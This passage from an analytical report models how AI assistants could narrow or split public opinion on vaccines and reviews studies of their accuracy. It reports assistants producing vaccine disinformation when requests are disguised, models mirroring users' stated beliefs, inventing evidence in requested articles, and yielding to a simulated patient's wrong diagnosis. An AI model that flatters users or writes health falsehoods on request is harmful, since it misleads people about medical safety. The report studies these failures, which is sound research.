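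Ten units could be anything from ten months to fifty years, depending on whether a unit is a month or five years. All the sources' positions would have to stay fixed for that whole time. Companies revise their assistants every few months and governments change every few years, so the public might never get near the equilibrium in the table. Over a short period, the model predicts firmer agreement among people who already support vaccination and very little change in the overall spread.

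### One assistant or two rivals

Two rivals with a combined strength of 0.5 lower the spread only slightly, to 0.70. Each deepens the well on its own side by the same amount, so the relative sizes of the two camps hardly change. The spread falls because people within each camp move slightly closer together.

This result holds only if the rRival assistants are about equally strong. If the favourable assistant has a strength of 0.3 and the hostile one 0.2, about 10% of people end up below zero and the spread falls to 0.62. With the strengths reversed, 21% end up below zero and the spread rises to 0.79. Competing companies would therefore preserve the present division only if their products disagreed about vaccines and had similar influence.

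Models built on different assumptions, including the averaging models described earlier, also predict that disagreeing sources keep people apart. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a person who hears from two opposed sources equally often. If the person moves halfway towards each source they hear, in the long run their opinion is equally likely to be anywhere between the two. On the vaccination scale, with the sources at −1 and +1, the standard deviation of their opinion is 0.58. If they move only a tenth of the way each time, it is 0.23. With a single source it would be zero. Two rival assistants could therefore make opinions vary even in a population that started out in full agreement, without any other random influence.

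*The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Out, Tu and colleagues, 2024) examines two opposed media outlets in a network of people who remain partly attached to their initial opinions. Each person follows one outlet. When the outlets are equally influential and everyone has the same number of contacts, the sum of all opinions does not change. But when one outlet has even one more follower than the other, it can eventually bring almost everyone to its extreme.

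That second result depends on how the outlets behave. After opinions settle, each outlet moves to a position a fixed proportion above or below the current average, so the stronger one keeps moving further out and the public keeps following. An assistant that stays at +1 does not move outward, so in the influencer model a small advantage shifts opinion moderately and the shift then stops.

Conversation between people also affects whether their views become more alike. Zheng and Porter (2026), in *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence*, simulated 10,000 people who talked only to others whose opinions differed from theirs by less than a set threshold. One time in ten, a person instead heard from one of two media sources with exactly opposite positions, and was more likely to hear from the one closer to their own opinion. As in other bounded confidence models,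 a low threshold split people into two groups and a higher one produced a single group.

When the sources were far enough apart, that single group moved slowly from the middle towards one of them at random. In one run with the sources at −0.65 and +0.65, the group stopped moving after each person had had about 300 turns. A second large group appeared on the other side only after about 1,000 turns each, and it was still growing when the run ended at 5,000. So if people talk to one another enough, they can stay near agreement for a very long time despite two equal rival sources, a result the influencer model cannot produce.

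### How much depends on guesses

We chose the strength of 0.5, and other values give very different results. The next table changes only the assistant's strength, keeping its position at +1 and its width at 1. The last column is exp(b/(2D)), the factor by which the assistant raises the density of opinion at its own position relative to positions beyond its reach.

| Strength of the assistant | Share below 0 | Spread | Crowding factor |
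|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 0.72 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.52 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.38 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.25 | 148 |

In the model, a strength of 0.1 leaves a substantial minority on the deniers' side, while a strength of 1 nearly eliminates it. Either value would be a defensible guess for an assistant that hundreds of millions of people use but most rarely ask about vaccines.

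The amount of random drift matters just as much, because the formula divides every strength by it. Here the assistant again has a strength of 0.5, and the final column gives the average time from −1 to +1 with the assistant present.

| Random drift (D) | Below 0, without and with the assistant | Spread, without and with | Time from −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4%, less than 0.1% | 0.42, 0.19 | 58 |
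| 0.1 | 16%, 2% | 0.72, 0.38 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 30%, 14% | 1.03, 0.79 | 10 |

With less drift, the assistant has a larger effect in the end, but the effect takes longer to appear. When D is 0.05, the deniers' camp almost vanishes, but the average denier takes more than three times as long to reach the experts' position as when D is 0.1.

Today's survey does not settle the value of D, because the deniers' strength can be adjusted to put 16% of people below zero at more than one value of D. With D at 0.05, the deniers need to be somewhat stronger. The assistant would then reduce their side from 16% to roughly 0.2%, a tenth of the figure in the main table, although both versions of the model fit the survey equally well. With D at 0.2, the adjustment hardly works, because 16% of people would be below zero even if the deniers had no strength at all. This is slight evidence against so much drift, but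 only if the guesses about the experts and about moderation are right.

If every strength, the pull of moderation and the random drift all double, the equilibrium stays the same and everything happens twice as fast. Even a perfect survey of current opinion could therefore reveal only the ratios between these quantities. To learn how quickly an assistant would act, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, and preferably observe what happens after a source changes its position. *Inference of interaction kernels in mean-field models of opinion dynamics* (2022) notes that the parameters of opinion models are difficult to measure reliably and directly from observations. It treats the task as an inverse problem, working backwards from changes in opinion to the rules that produced them.

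### Does the direction hold in other models?

The percentages depend on guesses, but the direction of the effect is more robust. If the public starts out mostly favourable, an assistant at +1 narrows opinion in this model at every strength and every level of drift in the tables above. Some other models predict the opposite because they make a different assumption.

*The Effect of Influencers on Societal Polarization* (Betts and Bliuc, 2022) simulates 200 people with opinions on a scale from −1 to +1, plus one influencer who never changes position. People in the model move away from opinions that are too far from their own. An influencer at +1 always made the population polarise faster, however wide its reach. A neutral influencer slowed polarisation if it could attract people up to 0.5 or 0.9 away, but sped it up if it attracted only those within 0.1, because it then repelled almost everyone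 else.

Betts and Bliuc call an influencer at +1 an extremist. On the vaccination scale, +1 is the mainstream medical position, but the arithmetic would be the same. If deniers became more hostile whenever an assistant told them that vaccines were safe, the assistant would push them towards −1 while drawing everyone else towards +1. The influencer model's prediction fails if this kind of backlash is common, which experiments can test by having sceptics talk to an assistant. However, all of the runs used settings under which the population would have polarised anyway, so they show how an influencer changes the speed of polarisation but provide little evidence about a public that might otherwise agree.

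González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci, in *Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence*, found that a message can divide people without repelling anyone. They used Robert Axelrod's model of culture, in which each person has a list of traits and can influence only neighbours who already share at least one of them. In the main example, 2,500 people had ten traits each, with 35 possible values per trait. Without a broadcast message, they all came to share a single culture. When they gave a message a small part of their attention, they all adopted the culture in it. But when they turned to the message more than about 5% of the time, they split into separate groups, and the number of groups grew as the message got more attention.

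This happens because people who have something in common with a strong message quickly adopt all of it. Their neighbours who share nothing with the message then share nothing with the converts either, so nobody can influence them any more. A weaker message leaves time for people to influence one another and win over those neighbours. *Opinion dynamics* (2016), a review of the field, adds that time spent with the message leaves less time for other people. Something similar could happen with an assistant if parents who consult it stop discussing vaccines with doubtful friends.

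But this lasts only if isolated people stay isolated. Axelrod's rule guarantees that, because two people with no shared traits cannot influence each other and nothing else changes their minds. In Cicala and colleagues' model, random drift eventually brings everyone within reach of every source. Real people seem closer to the second model, since illness, new babies and new friends do change minds, but that may take so long that isolated groups survive for many years.

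The effect of rivals is the more secure of the two findings. Models with averaging, stubborn attachment to first opinions, and fading influence all imply that disagreeing sources prevent full agreement, or at least preserve existing differences. Zheng and Porter's result is a partial exception, but it requires a lot of conversation among people willing to listen to one another.

There is also direct evidence against trusting the numbers from models of this kind. In *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026) tested four such models, including those of Deffuant and colleagues and of Hegselmann and Krause, on several topics in the European Social Survey. They fitted each model to the early years of data, then used it to predict the next round of the survey from the opinions in the previous one. They compared these predictions with a forecast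 of no change. The models did well on artificial data that they had generated, but failed to predict the real surveys. During fitting, most of them came to "freeze", which means that they performed best by copying the previous round.

Moor-Smith and Carpentras conclude that real opinion change appears completely incompatible with the four models they tested. One would also expect freezing if opinions move very slowly, as they do between camps in the influencer model, because a few years of data would then contain little movement to learn from. Cicala and colleagues' model was not among the four. Until it passes the same test, the 2% in the table illustrates how the model works and should not be quoted as a forecast.

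## Whether different assistants take the same position on vaccines

Two equally influential assistants with opposing positions on vaccines would leave the public about as divided as before. The predicted narrowing of views therefore depends on the leading assistants holding roughly the same position.

Assistants don't have to take exactly the same position on vaccines to act as a single source. In Cicala and colleagues' formula, each assistant adds a well to the landscape of opinion, and wells that are close together merge. Two equally strong assistants with a width of 1 make a single well, midway between their positions, if those positions are less than about 1.4 apart. If the positions are 0.8 and +1, the well is 99% as deep as that of one assistant with their combined strength. If they are 0 and +1, the well is at 0.5 and only 78% as deep. With a width of 0.5, the limit falls to about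 0.7, so assistants at 0 and +1 would act as two separate sources.

Small differences between brands therefore hardly matter, but it would make a considerable difference if a popular brand were neutral or leaned towards the deniers.

### How accurate the assistants are

The most recent systematic comparison is *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (March 2026). In it, Siebielec and Raciborski asked the free versions of four assistants 90 multiple-choice questions in Polish, starting a new chat for each question. The questions came from a website that Poland's National Institute of Public Health created with vaccine specialists. They covered nine topics, including HPV, rabies, side effects and Covid-19 vaccines for children.

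| Assistant | Model | Correct answers out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini 3 | 88 (98%) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87 (97%) |
| Copilot | ChatGPT-5.3 Instant | 83 (92%) |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT-5.3 | 77 (86%) |

ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Copilot had about 91% of assistant traffic in December 2025, though that figure may miss people who use Meta AI inside WhatsApp or Grok inside X. If the four agree, most users get much the same answers. ChatGPT did significantly worse than Gemini and DeepSeek. Chance could explain the other gaps, including the one between ChatGPT and Copilot, which ran on a version of the same model.

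All four assistants chose the wrong description of the chickenpox vaccine, so the question itself may be flawed. ChatGPT and Copilot also gave wrong answers to the more sensitive question of whether the mRNA in Covid-19 vaccines causes long-term side effects.

In a much larger test, *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, Chen, Wass and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on VaxEval, a benchmark they built from 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines in English, Spanish and Chinese. The overall share of answers that matched the reference answer ranged from 78% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 90% for GPT-4o. Even the newest models tested, such as GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Llama 4, are now outdated, so the scores do not describe today's products.

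The six newer models scored 78% to 89% on dosing and recommendations, and 91% to 97% on correcting misconceptions. Their scores were higher and closer together on misconceptions, which are what a worried parent is most likely to ask about.

Some assistants scored very differently depending on the language. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 88% in English but 46% in Chinese. The questions were not the same in each language, which may explain part of such gaps. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 the same 100 questions in all three languages, each model did about equally well in each language.

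An audit in *BMJ Open* produced a much worse figure. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions on each of five subjects in February 2025. Two experts per subject rated the answers, and they judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic. That figure is easy to misapply to vaccines because it also covers stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, where the chatbots did worst.

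The chatbots did best on vaccines, with a mean z-score of −2.57, compared with +4.35 for nutrition (lower scores mean fewer problems). The researchers wrote the questions to steer the chatbots towards misinformation, so the error rate in ordinary use is probably lower. According to HealthDay (2026), overall quality did not differ significantly between the five chatbots, although Grok gave more highly problematic answers than expected by chance.

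### Why an accuracy score is not a position

A test score counts an assistant's mistakes but doesn't show whether they favour or oppose vaccination, so an assistant that answers 86% of questions correctly should not be placed at 0.86 on the opinion scale. In the VaxEval test, one model erred in favour of vaccination by failing to recognise pregnancy as a reason not to have a live vaccine. Another recommended only two doses to people who needed three.

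Chen and colleagues sorted 150 wrong answers by type. About half were vague generalisations that ignored the rules for the vaccine in question, and most of the others misapplied rules about timing, age or who should not have a vaccine. Opposition to vaccines was not among the types of error they listed.

Many test questions have nothing to do with attitudes. Siebielec and Raciborski asked how mandatory vaccinations differ from recommended ones in Poland, a question that a well-informed campaigner against mandates could answer correctly. An assistant could also get every fact right and still seem neutral on vaccination, for example by giving a rare side effect as much space as the disease.

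Stance needs to be measured separately, and *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* (Laily, 2026) comes closest to doing so. In February 2025, researchers posing as a 22-year-old man or woman held two conversations with each of ChatGPT 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Docus, a specialised health chatbot. Each conversation had 21 to 24 questions, drawn from popular Google searches and a questionnaire that measures belief in vaccine conspiracies. The researchers classed every answer as for, neutral on or against HPV vaccination.

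No answer was against. Favourable answers were the most common kind from ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Docus, while Claude's were most often neutral.

That does not mean Claude's position is 0. Even an enthusiastic doctor might answer a question about the number of doses neutrally, and three categories are too coarse to separate mild support from none. Claude's answers averaged 188 words, compared with ChatGPT's 436, which left less room for encouragement. But length cannot fully explain the difference, because Docus gave even shorter answers and most often took a favourable stance.

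If the difference was real, it would have weakened the assistants' combined influence only a little, since ChatGPT had far more visitors than Claude. Both models are now obsolete.

Experts have also rated how well one assistant rebuts false claims. In *Evaluating the reliability and information quality of ChatGPT responses on vaccine hesitancy*, Can Güvercin, Koçak and Aytekin (2026) asked nine specialists to rate ChatGPT-4o's answers to 20 common questions, collected on 4 August 2025. On a scale from 1 to 10, the answers averaged 8.9 for scientific accuracy and 8.0 for correcting misinformation. The answer about whether drug companies knowingly endanger children was among the best rated.

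Nobody seems to have placed several current assistants on a scale from opposition to support. Raters who did not know the brand could easily do this by reading whole answers and marking each one between −1 and +1. Until then, it is reasonable to assume that the main brands all lean towards the experts when people ask ordinary questions about vaccines, though how far is unknown.

### Requests for disinformation

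The assistants differ much more when a user asks them to present false claims as fact. Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, sent six assistants 90 such requests each between 27 and 30 November 2025. The requests covered six false health claims, including that vaccines cause autism. A third of the requests were direct and the rest were disguised. Modi and colleagues counted an answer as disinformation if it presented the claim as true with no correction or disclaimer.

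| Assistant | Disinformation from 30 direct requests | Disinformation from 60 disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 58 |
| Copilot | 14 | 46 |
| Grok | 19 | 35 |
| Meta AI | 14 | 52 |

Whether an assistant writes disinformation on request has little to do with how accurate it is otherwise. Gemini wrote disinformation in response to nearly every disguised request, yet the same generation of Gemini ranked first in the Polish test four months later. ChatGPT ranked last in that test but refused or corrected every request here.

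These results therefore do not show that Gemini or Copilot would side with the deniers when a parent simply asks whether a vaccine is safe. Someone who asks for an article claiming that vaccines cause autism probably means to publish it, and its readers may never learn that an assistant wrote it. In the influencer model, this adds to the deniers' strength without changing the assistant's own position. The same assistant could pull its users towards +1 while supplying material to the source at −1.

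Safeguards also change between versions, sometimes for the worse. Copilot refused every direct request in a similar test in 2023 but complied with nearly half in 2025, while ChatGPT and Gemini both improved. In the 2025 test, Copilot and ChatGPT behaved completely differently even though they ran on closely related OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so the name of the underlying model is a poor guide to how a product behaves.

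### When the CDC broke with the doctors

An assistant can easily agree with the experts only while the experts and the authorities agree with each other. In the United States they stopped agreeing about autism on 19 November 2025, when the CDC rewrote a page on its website. The old page stated that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* reports that the new page stated that studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". *CDC Site Now Denies Scientific Conclusion That Vaccines Don't Cause Autism* (Stobbe, 2025) reports that the new page also called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim".

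Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link* (2025) connects the change to a campaign by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. Medical societies objected at once. Guts and Growth's *CDC Website Changed to Include False Claims About Autism and Vaccines* (2025) reproduces the response of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which joined more than 40 other groups in condemning the change. The academy cited over 40 high-quality studies of more than 5.6 million people that found no link between vaccines and autism.

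By August 2026, many paediatricians felt they could not send families to the CDC for information, and some were writing their own (Brown, 2026, *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance*).

No published study appears to have compared the same assistant's answers before and after the change, so the evidence on whether assistants' answers shifted too is indirect.

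The disinformation test began eight days after the CDC rewrote its page. ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation on any of the six claims, so neither presented the autism claim as fact. But an answer that only repeated the CDC's new statement that a link had not been ruled out might not have counted as disinformation.

*CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes a later, informal test by the Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics (CHIBE) at the University of Pennsylvania, published in October 2026. ChatGPT strongly recommended the measles vaccine, cited the CDC's two-dose schedule, and answered that, on the best available evidence, the vaccine does not cause autism. So nearly a year after the CDC changed its position on autism, ChatGPT still relied on the agency for the dose schedule but had not adopted its new position.

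GPT-4 had given a similar answer on autism before the change, according to Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information*. The two answers come from different models and different questions, so comparing them is a poor test, but they count against the idea that ChatGPT repeats whatever is on the CDC's website.

There are at least two possible reasons. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, so one rewritten page does little to outweigh decades of studies and articles that found no link. OpenAI may also have adjusted how ChatGPT handles the subject. The evidence cannot distinguish between these explanations. The older text would protect users of every assistant to some extent, but a company's adjustment protects only its own users, and only until the company reverses it.

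### If an assistant follows official sources

Older training text does less to keep an assistant's answers stable when the assistant searches the web before answering. It may find an official page, such as one on the CDC's website, treat it as authoritative and summarise it. If the page changed that morning, the answer can change that afternoon for everyone who asks, including people who would never have visited the site. Leaflets and doctors' habits change far more slowly. A company can produce the same effect by instructing its assistant to prefer government sources.

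Assistants rely on official bodies. When Siebielec and Raciborski asked where to find information about vaccines, all four assistants recommended the World Health Organization. ChatGPT and Copilot also named the CDC, four months after the agency rewrote its autism page, while Gemini and DeepSeek named its European counterpart, the ECDC. If the two agencies come to disagree on more subjects, assistants that agree today could start to disagree because they follow different authorities.

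Users may not notice whose position they are getting. The specialists in Can Güvercin and colleagues' study gave ChatGPT-4o 4.5 out of 10 for naming its sources, by far its lowest mark. But in one exchange in *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of conversations with Grok on social media, Grok cited CDC data on the side effects of thimerosal, a vaccine preservative. When the user asked whether the CDC was reliable, Grok described its record as strong but not flawless.

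The US government launched the chatbot America.gov on 29 September 2026 with a promise that it would answer only from government sources. Gounder (2026) points out in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. According to Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Google's Gemini and Grok were both used in its development. The same model can therefore draw on the whole web in one product and only on government sources in another.

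Official sources can contradict official speeches, though. President Trump had claimed that the country required 72 "jabs" for children. America.gov answered that there was no such requirement, and that the CDC issues guidance for clinicians.

The chatbot's first days also showed how fast a single product can change for all its users. On its first day, it answered that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome of the 2020 election. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that a day later it declined to discuss past elections, but could not establish whether officials had altered the settings. Legum found that answers about grocery prices disappeared and came back within a day. These changes did not involve vaccines, but answers about vaccines could change just as quickly.

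The table below uses the influencer model to illustrate how much this could matter. It starts from the earlier conflict case, with the government at neutral and professional bodies at +1, and adds assistants with a combined strength of 0.5 and a width of 1. As before, we calculated the figures from the equilibrium formula.

| Position of the assistants | Share below 0 | Share above 0.5 | Average | Spread |
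|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistants | 38% | 43% | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| All stay with the professional bodies at +1 | 8% | 76% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Half stay at +1, half follow the government to 0 | 20% | 53% | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| All follow the government to 0 | 35% | 29% | 0.13 | 0.59 |

Opinion becomes more alike in all three cases with assistants, even when the brands split between the two authorities. A split this size does not keep people apart as rivals at opposite ends of the scale would. The choice of authority has a much larger effect on support for vaccination. If every assistant stays with the professional bodies, about three quarters of people end up above 0.5. If every assistant follows the government, fewer than a third do, a smaller share than with no assistants.

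## Whether different users and questions get the same answer

Even if every leading brand took the same position on vaccines, two people using the same product could still get different answers, depending on how they word the question, what they said earlier and what the product has stored about them.

### A simplified model

The effect of such differences is easiest to work out if pulls do not fade with distance. In this simplified version of the influencer model, every pull is proportional to the gap, however wide the gap is, and the assistant is the only source. A person with opinion x moves at the rate

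−ax + c(A − x)

Here a is the pull of moderation, A is the position of the assistant's answer, and c is the strength of that answer's pull. As before, a and the random drift D are both 0.1. We guess that c is 0.3, which makes the total pull κ = a + c = 0.4.

Opinions then form a single bell curve. In each unit of time, random drift adds 2D to the variance (the square of the spread), while the pulls remove 2κ times the variance. The two balance when the variance equals D/κ. Without an assistant, κ is 0.1 and the spread is 1.0. An assistant that gives everyone the same answer reduces the spread to 0.5. The position of that answer, A, changes the average opinion (0.75 if A is +1) but not the spread.

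Now suppose the assistant mirrors its users, so that its answer lies a fraction s of the way from A to the user's own opinion. The gap between user and answer shrinks by the same fraction, so c(1 − s) replaces c in the formula. At s = 0.5, the spread is 0.63 and the average falls from 0.75 to 0.6. At s = 1, the assistant has no effect.

Answers can also differ for reasons unrelated to the user's opinion. One father always asks about side effects and gets cautious answers, while another always asks about outbreaks and gets urgent ones. If these habits last, the two men settle at different points. A lasting difference of e in the answers moves a person's resting point by ce/κ, which is three quarters of e here. If the answers have variance v across users, this adds c²v/κ² to the variance of opinion. When v is 0.25, so that answers typically differ from the average by half a point on the scale,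 the spread is 0.63.

The same father might instead ask about fevers today and a measles outbreak next month. If the differences in the answers fade over a typical time τ, they add c²vτ/(κ(1 + κτ)). When v = 0.25 and τ = 1, the spread is only 0.54.

| The assistant's answers | Variance of opinion | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | D/a | 1.0 |
| Same answer for everyone | D/κ | 0.5 |
| Half mirrored (s = 0.5) | D/(a + c(1 − s)) | 0.63 |
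| Lasting differences (v = 0.25) | D/κ + c²v/κ² | 0.63 |
| Fading differences (v = 0.25, τ = 1) | D/κ + c²vτ/(κ(1 + κτ)) | 0.54 |

Lasting differences matter more because opinions respond slowly. In this model, a person needs about 1/κ, or 2.5 units of time, to move most of the way to a new resting point. If an urgent answer replaces a cautious one after a single unit, the cautious answer has had little time to change the person's opinion, and the effects of the two partly cancel. The fading differences in the table add only 29% as much variance as the lasting ones. If τ is very long, the two formulas give the same result.

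Lasting differences in the assistant's answers that are unrelated to users' opinions would cancel its effect, returning the spread to 1.0, only if their standard deviation were about 1.15, which is more than the distance between neutral and the experts. They offset more of the effect when combined with mirroring, which weakens the pull that keeps people's opinions close together. With s at 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 for lasting differences, the spread is 0.87.

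The linear model probably exaggerates the effect of mirroring, because in it people respond most to the answers furthest from their own view. In Cicala and colleagues' model people barely respond to such answers, so an answer partway towards their view can influence them more. The assistant considered earlier, at +1 with a strength of 0.5 and a width of 1, pulls a person at −1 with a force of only 0.018. If it mirrors halfway, it gives that person an answer at 0 and pulls ten times as strongly. Its pull on a supporter at 0.5 falls from 0.19 to 0.12.

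When we recalculated the equilibrium with half mirroring, the share of people below zero stayed at 2% and the spread was about 0.35, compared with 0.38 without mirroring. Mirroring of 0.9 weakened the assistant considerably, leaving 8% of people below zero and a spread of 0.55. Moderate mirroring is therefore harmful in only one of the two models, and the difference depends on whether sceptics take more notice of an answer closer to their own view. Near-complete mirroring makes the assistant weak in both models.

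### Sixty-six refutations

The most direct test of AI assistants on vaccination is *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* (Reis, Bayer and colleagues, 2026), by five employees of the vaccine manufacturer Pfizer. In July 2025 they put each of 11 myths from a list by the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which then ran on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.

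The researchers worded each myth in two ways. In one, a "curious skeptic" asked whether the myth was true. In the other, a "convinced believer" stated that clear evidence and an expert consensus supported it, and asked the assistant to compile the evidence. Two medical experts, who did not know which assistant wrote each answer, judged that all 66 answers refuted the myth. The median score for scientific accuracy was 4.5 out of 5 for both wordings.

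But the answers given to believers, who most needed a clear explanation, were harder to follow. The experts gave 97% of the answers to sceptics at least 4 out of 5 for clarity, but only 70% of the answers to believers. On a standard readability scale, where lower scores mean harder text and 0 to 30 suits a university graduate, Gemini's answers scored 37.8 for sceptics and 30.0 for believers, and Claude's scored 27.2 and 21.0.

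This is good evidence that the big three did not simply agree with a believer in mid-2025, but weaker evidence that everyone gets the same answer. The experts recorded only whether an answer refuted the myth, so answers at 0.3 and 1 on the opinion scale could both have passed. None of the 33 believer questions produced a failure, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%.

The test was also easy. Reis and colleagues asked a single question per conversation, cleared the chat history each time, and used myths so well known that a public agency had already published rebuttals. Someone who believes a vaccine myth may argue back, may have used the assistant for a year, and may have picked up a recent rumour. Other studies have tested each of these conditions, but mostly on subjects other than vaccines.

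### When the user has an opinion

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with its user rather than with the facts. Most tests count how often a model gives in to the user, which can't be converted into a value of s. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measured something much closer to s. They wrote 349 claims on seven kinds of subject and had language models write 32 prompts about each, some from users who seemed to believe the claim and others from users who seemed to doubt it. Other models then estimated how much confidence in the claim each prompt and each answer expressed.

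The Pander Score is 100 times the slope of the line relating the answer to the user's apparent belief. A score of 20 means that the answer moves a fifth as far as the user's apparent belief, in the same direction. That corresponds to s = 0.2, except that the score uses log-odds, which stretch out probabilities near 0 and 1.

In August 2026, the flagship models' scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The highest score, taken at face value as s = 0.28, would raise the spread in the linear model only from 0.50 to 0.56. The exact figures are uncertain because two models wrote the prompts, and every model tested scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's prompts than on the other's. The ranking of the models was nearly the same on both sets of prompts.

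The scores rose sharply when users gave the assistant a task instead of discussing the claim. Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where the truth clearly mattered to the user, and the flagship models still scored between 17 and 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19. At s = 0.7, the spread in the linear model is 0.73, so nearly half of the assistant's narrowing effect disappears. A parent who asks "is it safe to delay the MMR vaccine?" may therefore get a firmer correction than one who asks for a delayed schedule to take to the doctor.

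For well-established facts, however, even a high score changes the probability in the answer only slightly. Suppose an assistant answers a neutral user as if a false claim were 5% likely. With a score of 28, its answer would imply about 3% for a user who seems to think the claim 20% likely and about 7% for one who seems to think it 80% likely. With a score of 70, those figures would be 2% and 12%. All of these answers would count as refutations, which helps to explain how every answer in the Pfizer study could pass while other tests find a good deal of mirroring.

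How a person phrases an opinion also affects the answer. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 open-weight models (which anybody can download) about 42,000 factual questions, with a correct or an incorrect opinion worded in 21 ways. Every model did best when the user suggested the right answer and worst when the user suggested a wrong one. If the same happens with vaccines, the assistant would mirror its users' views, giving well-informed people better answers than misinformed people.

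Confident opinions had more influence than hesitant ones, but it made almost no difference whether the user claimed to be an expert. Presenting a wrong opinion as one that the user and the model shared had the strongest effect, cutting accuracy from about 57% to 28%. But that prompt ended with a question about what "we" think the answer is, so a model that repeats the stated opinion may only be answering the question literally. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert had the next strongest effect and lowered accuracy by 16 points. Larger models repeated wrong opinions less often.

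In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) nudged six models in opposite directions on the same question. On contested yes-or-no questions, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 4B were typically more than four times as likely to answer yes when nudged towards yes as when nudged away from it. The Claude models generally moved less, and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved slightly against the nudge. These ratios are probably much larger than they would be for a question about vaccine safety, because the questions had no agreed answer and the models had to answer in a single word, which left no room to hedge.

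A company can change how much its assistant mirrors users, but telling it not to doesn't always work. When Bhalla and Gligorić added an instruction not to be sycophantic, mirroring decreased in some models and increased in others. It fell to nearly zero in most models when they first worked out what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. *When helpfulness backfires* tested older models with requests to write medical misinformation that treated two names for one drug as different drugs. When the prompt allowed refusal, GPT-4o turned down 31 of 50 requests, but a Llama model did no better than before.

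### Assumptions inside the question

People often take a false belief for granted instead of stating it. Someone who asks "Which ingredient in the MMR vaccine triggers autism?" assumes that the vaccine causes autism, and an assistant could reply with facts about ingredients without correcting the mistake.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested this with Minerva-7B, a small language model. When a prompt asserted a falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model made between one and four errors, depending on the wording. When the prompt assumed the same falsehood and asked about something else, such as the population of "London, capital of France", it made 18 errors. The model could correct these falsehoods but usually did so only when asked for the truth. Today's assistants are far more capable, so these results can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in them.

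Larger models have a similar weakness. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims, nearly 2,000 of them about health, into questions with five levels of pressure to accept the claim. The first level was neutral, the second hinted at the claim, the third took it for granted, the fourth requested an article supporting it, and the fifth demanded one. Averaged over all five levels, models that reason step by step before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. At the fifth level, the range was 37% to 70%.

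Reasoning improved overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points, and it made the answers more decisive, including the wrong ones. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 43% of them, the model had selected favourable evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. About 12% contained invented evidence, nearly always in response to a request for an article.

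These failure rates should not be applied directly to vaccine myths. About four fifths of the claims came from a game that rewarded players for writing false statements that were hard to spot, which is why many were obscure details from Wikipedia. A model with no information about a minor battle is unlikely to correct a false date for it, but the claim that vaccines cause autism appears thousands of times in every assistant's training data. The results are more relevant to new rumours and to half-truths, such as the belief that spacing out vaccines is healthier.

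The wording of a medical question can also affect the answer. *FramingQA* (2026) compared differently worded questions about the same facts in medicine, law, finance and robotics. Nine open models often changed their answers to match the user's implied view, and a model that scored well on one wording was not necessarily consistent across the others.

### When the user argues back

Longer conversations give users more chances to change the assistant's answer. In Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues' *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), nine models diagnosed 1,391 written cases. A simulated patient then insisted for three turns on a particular incorrect diagnosis, without mentioning any new symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis as their leading one in 23% of conversations. Most changes of diagnosis came after the first objection.

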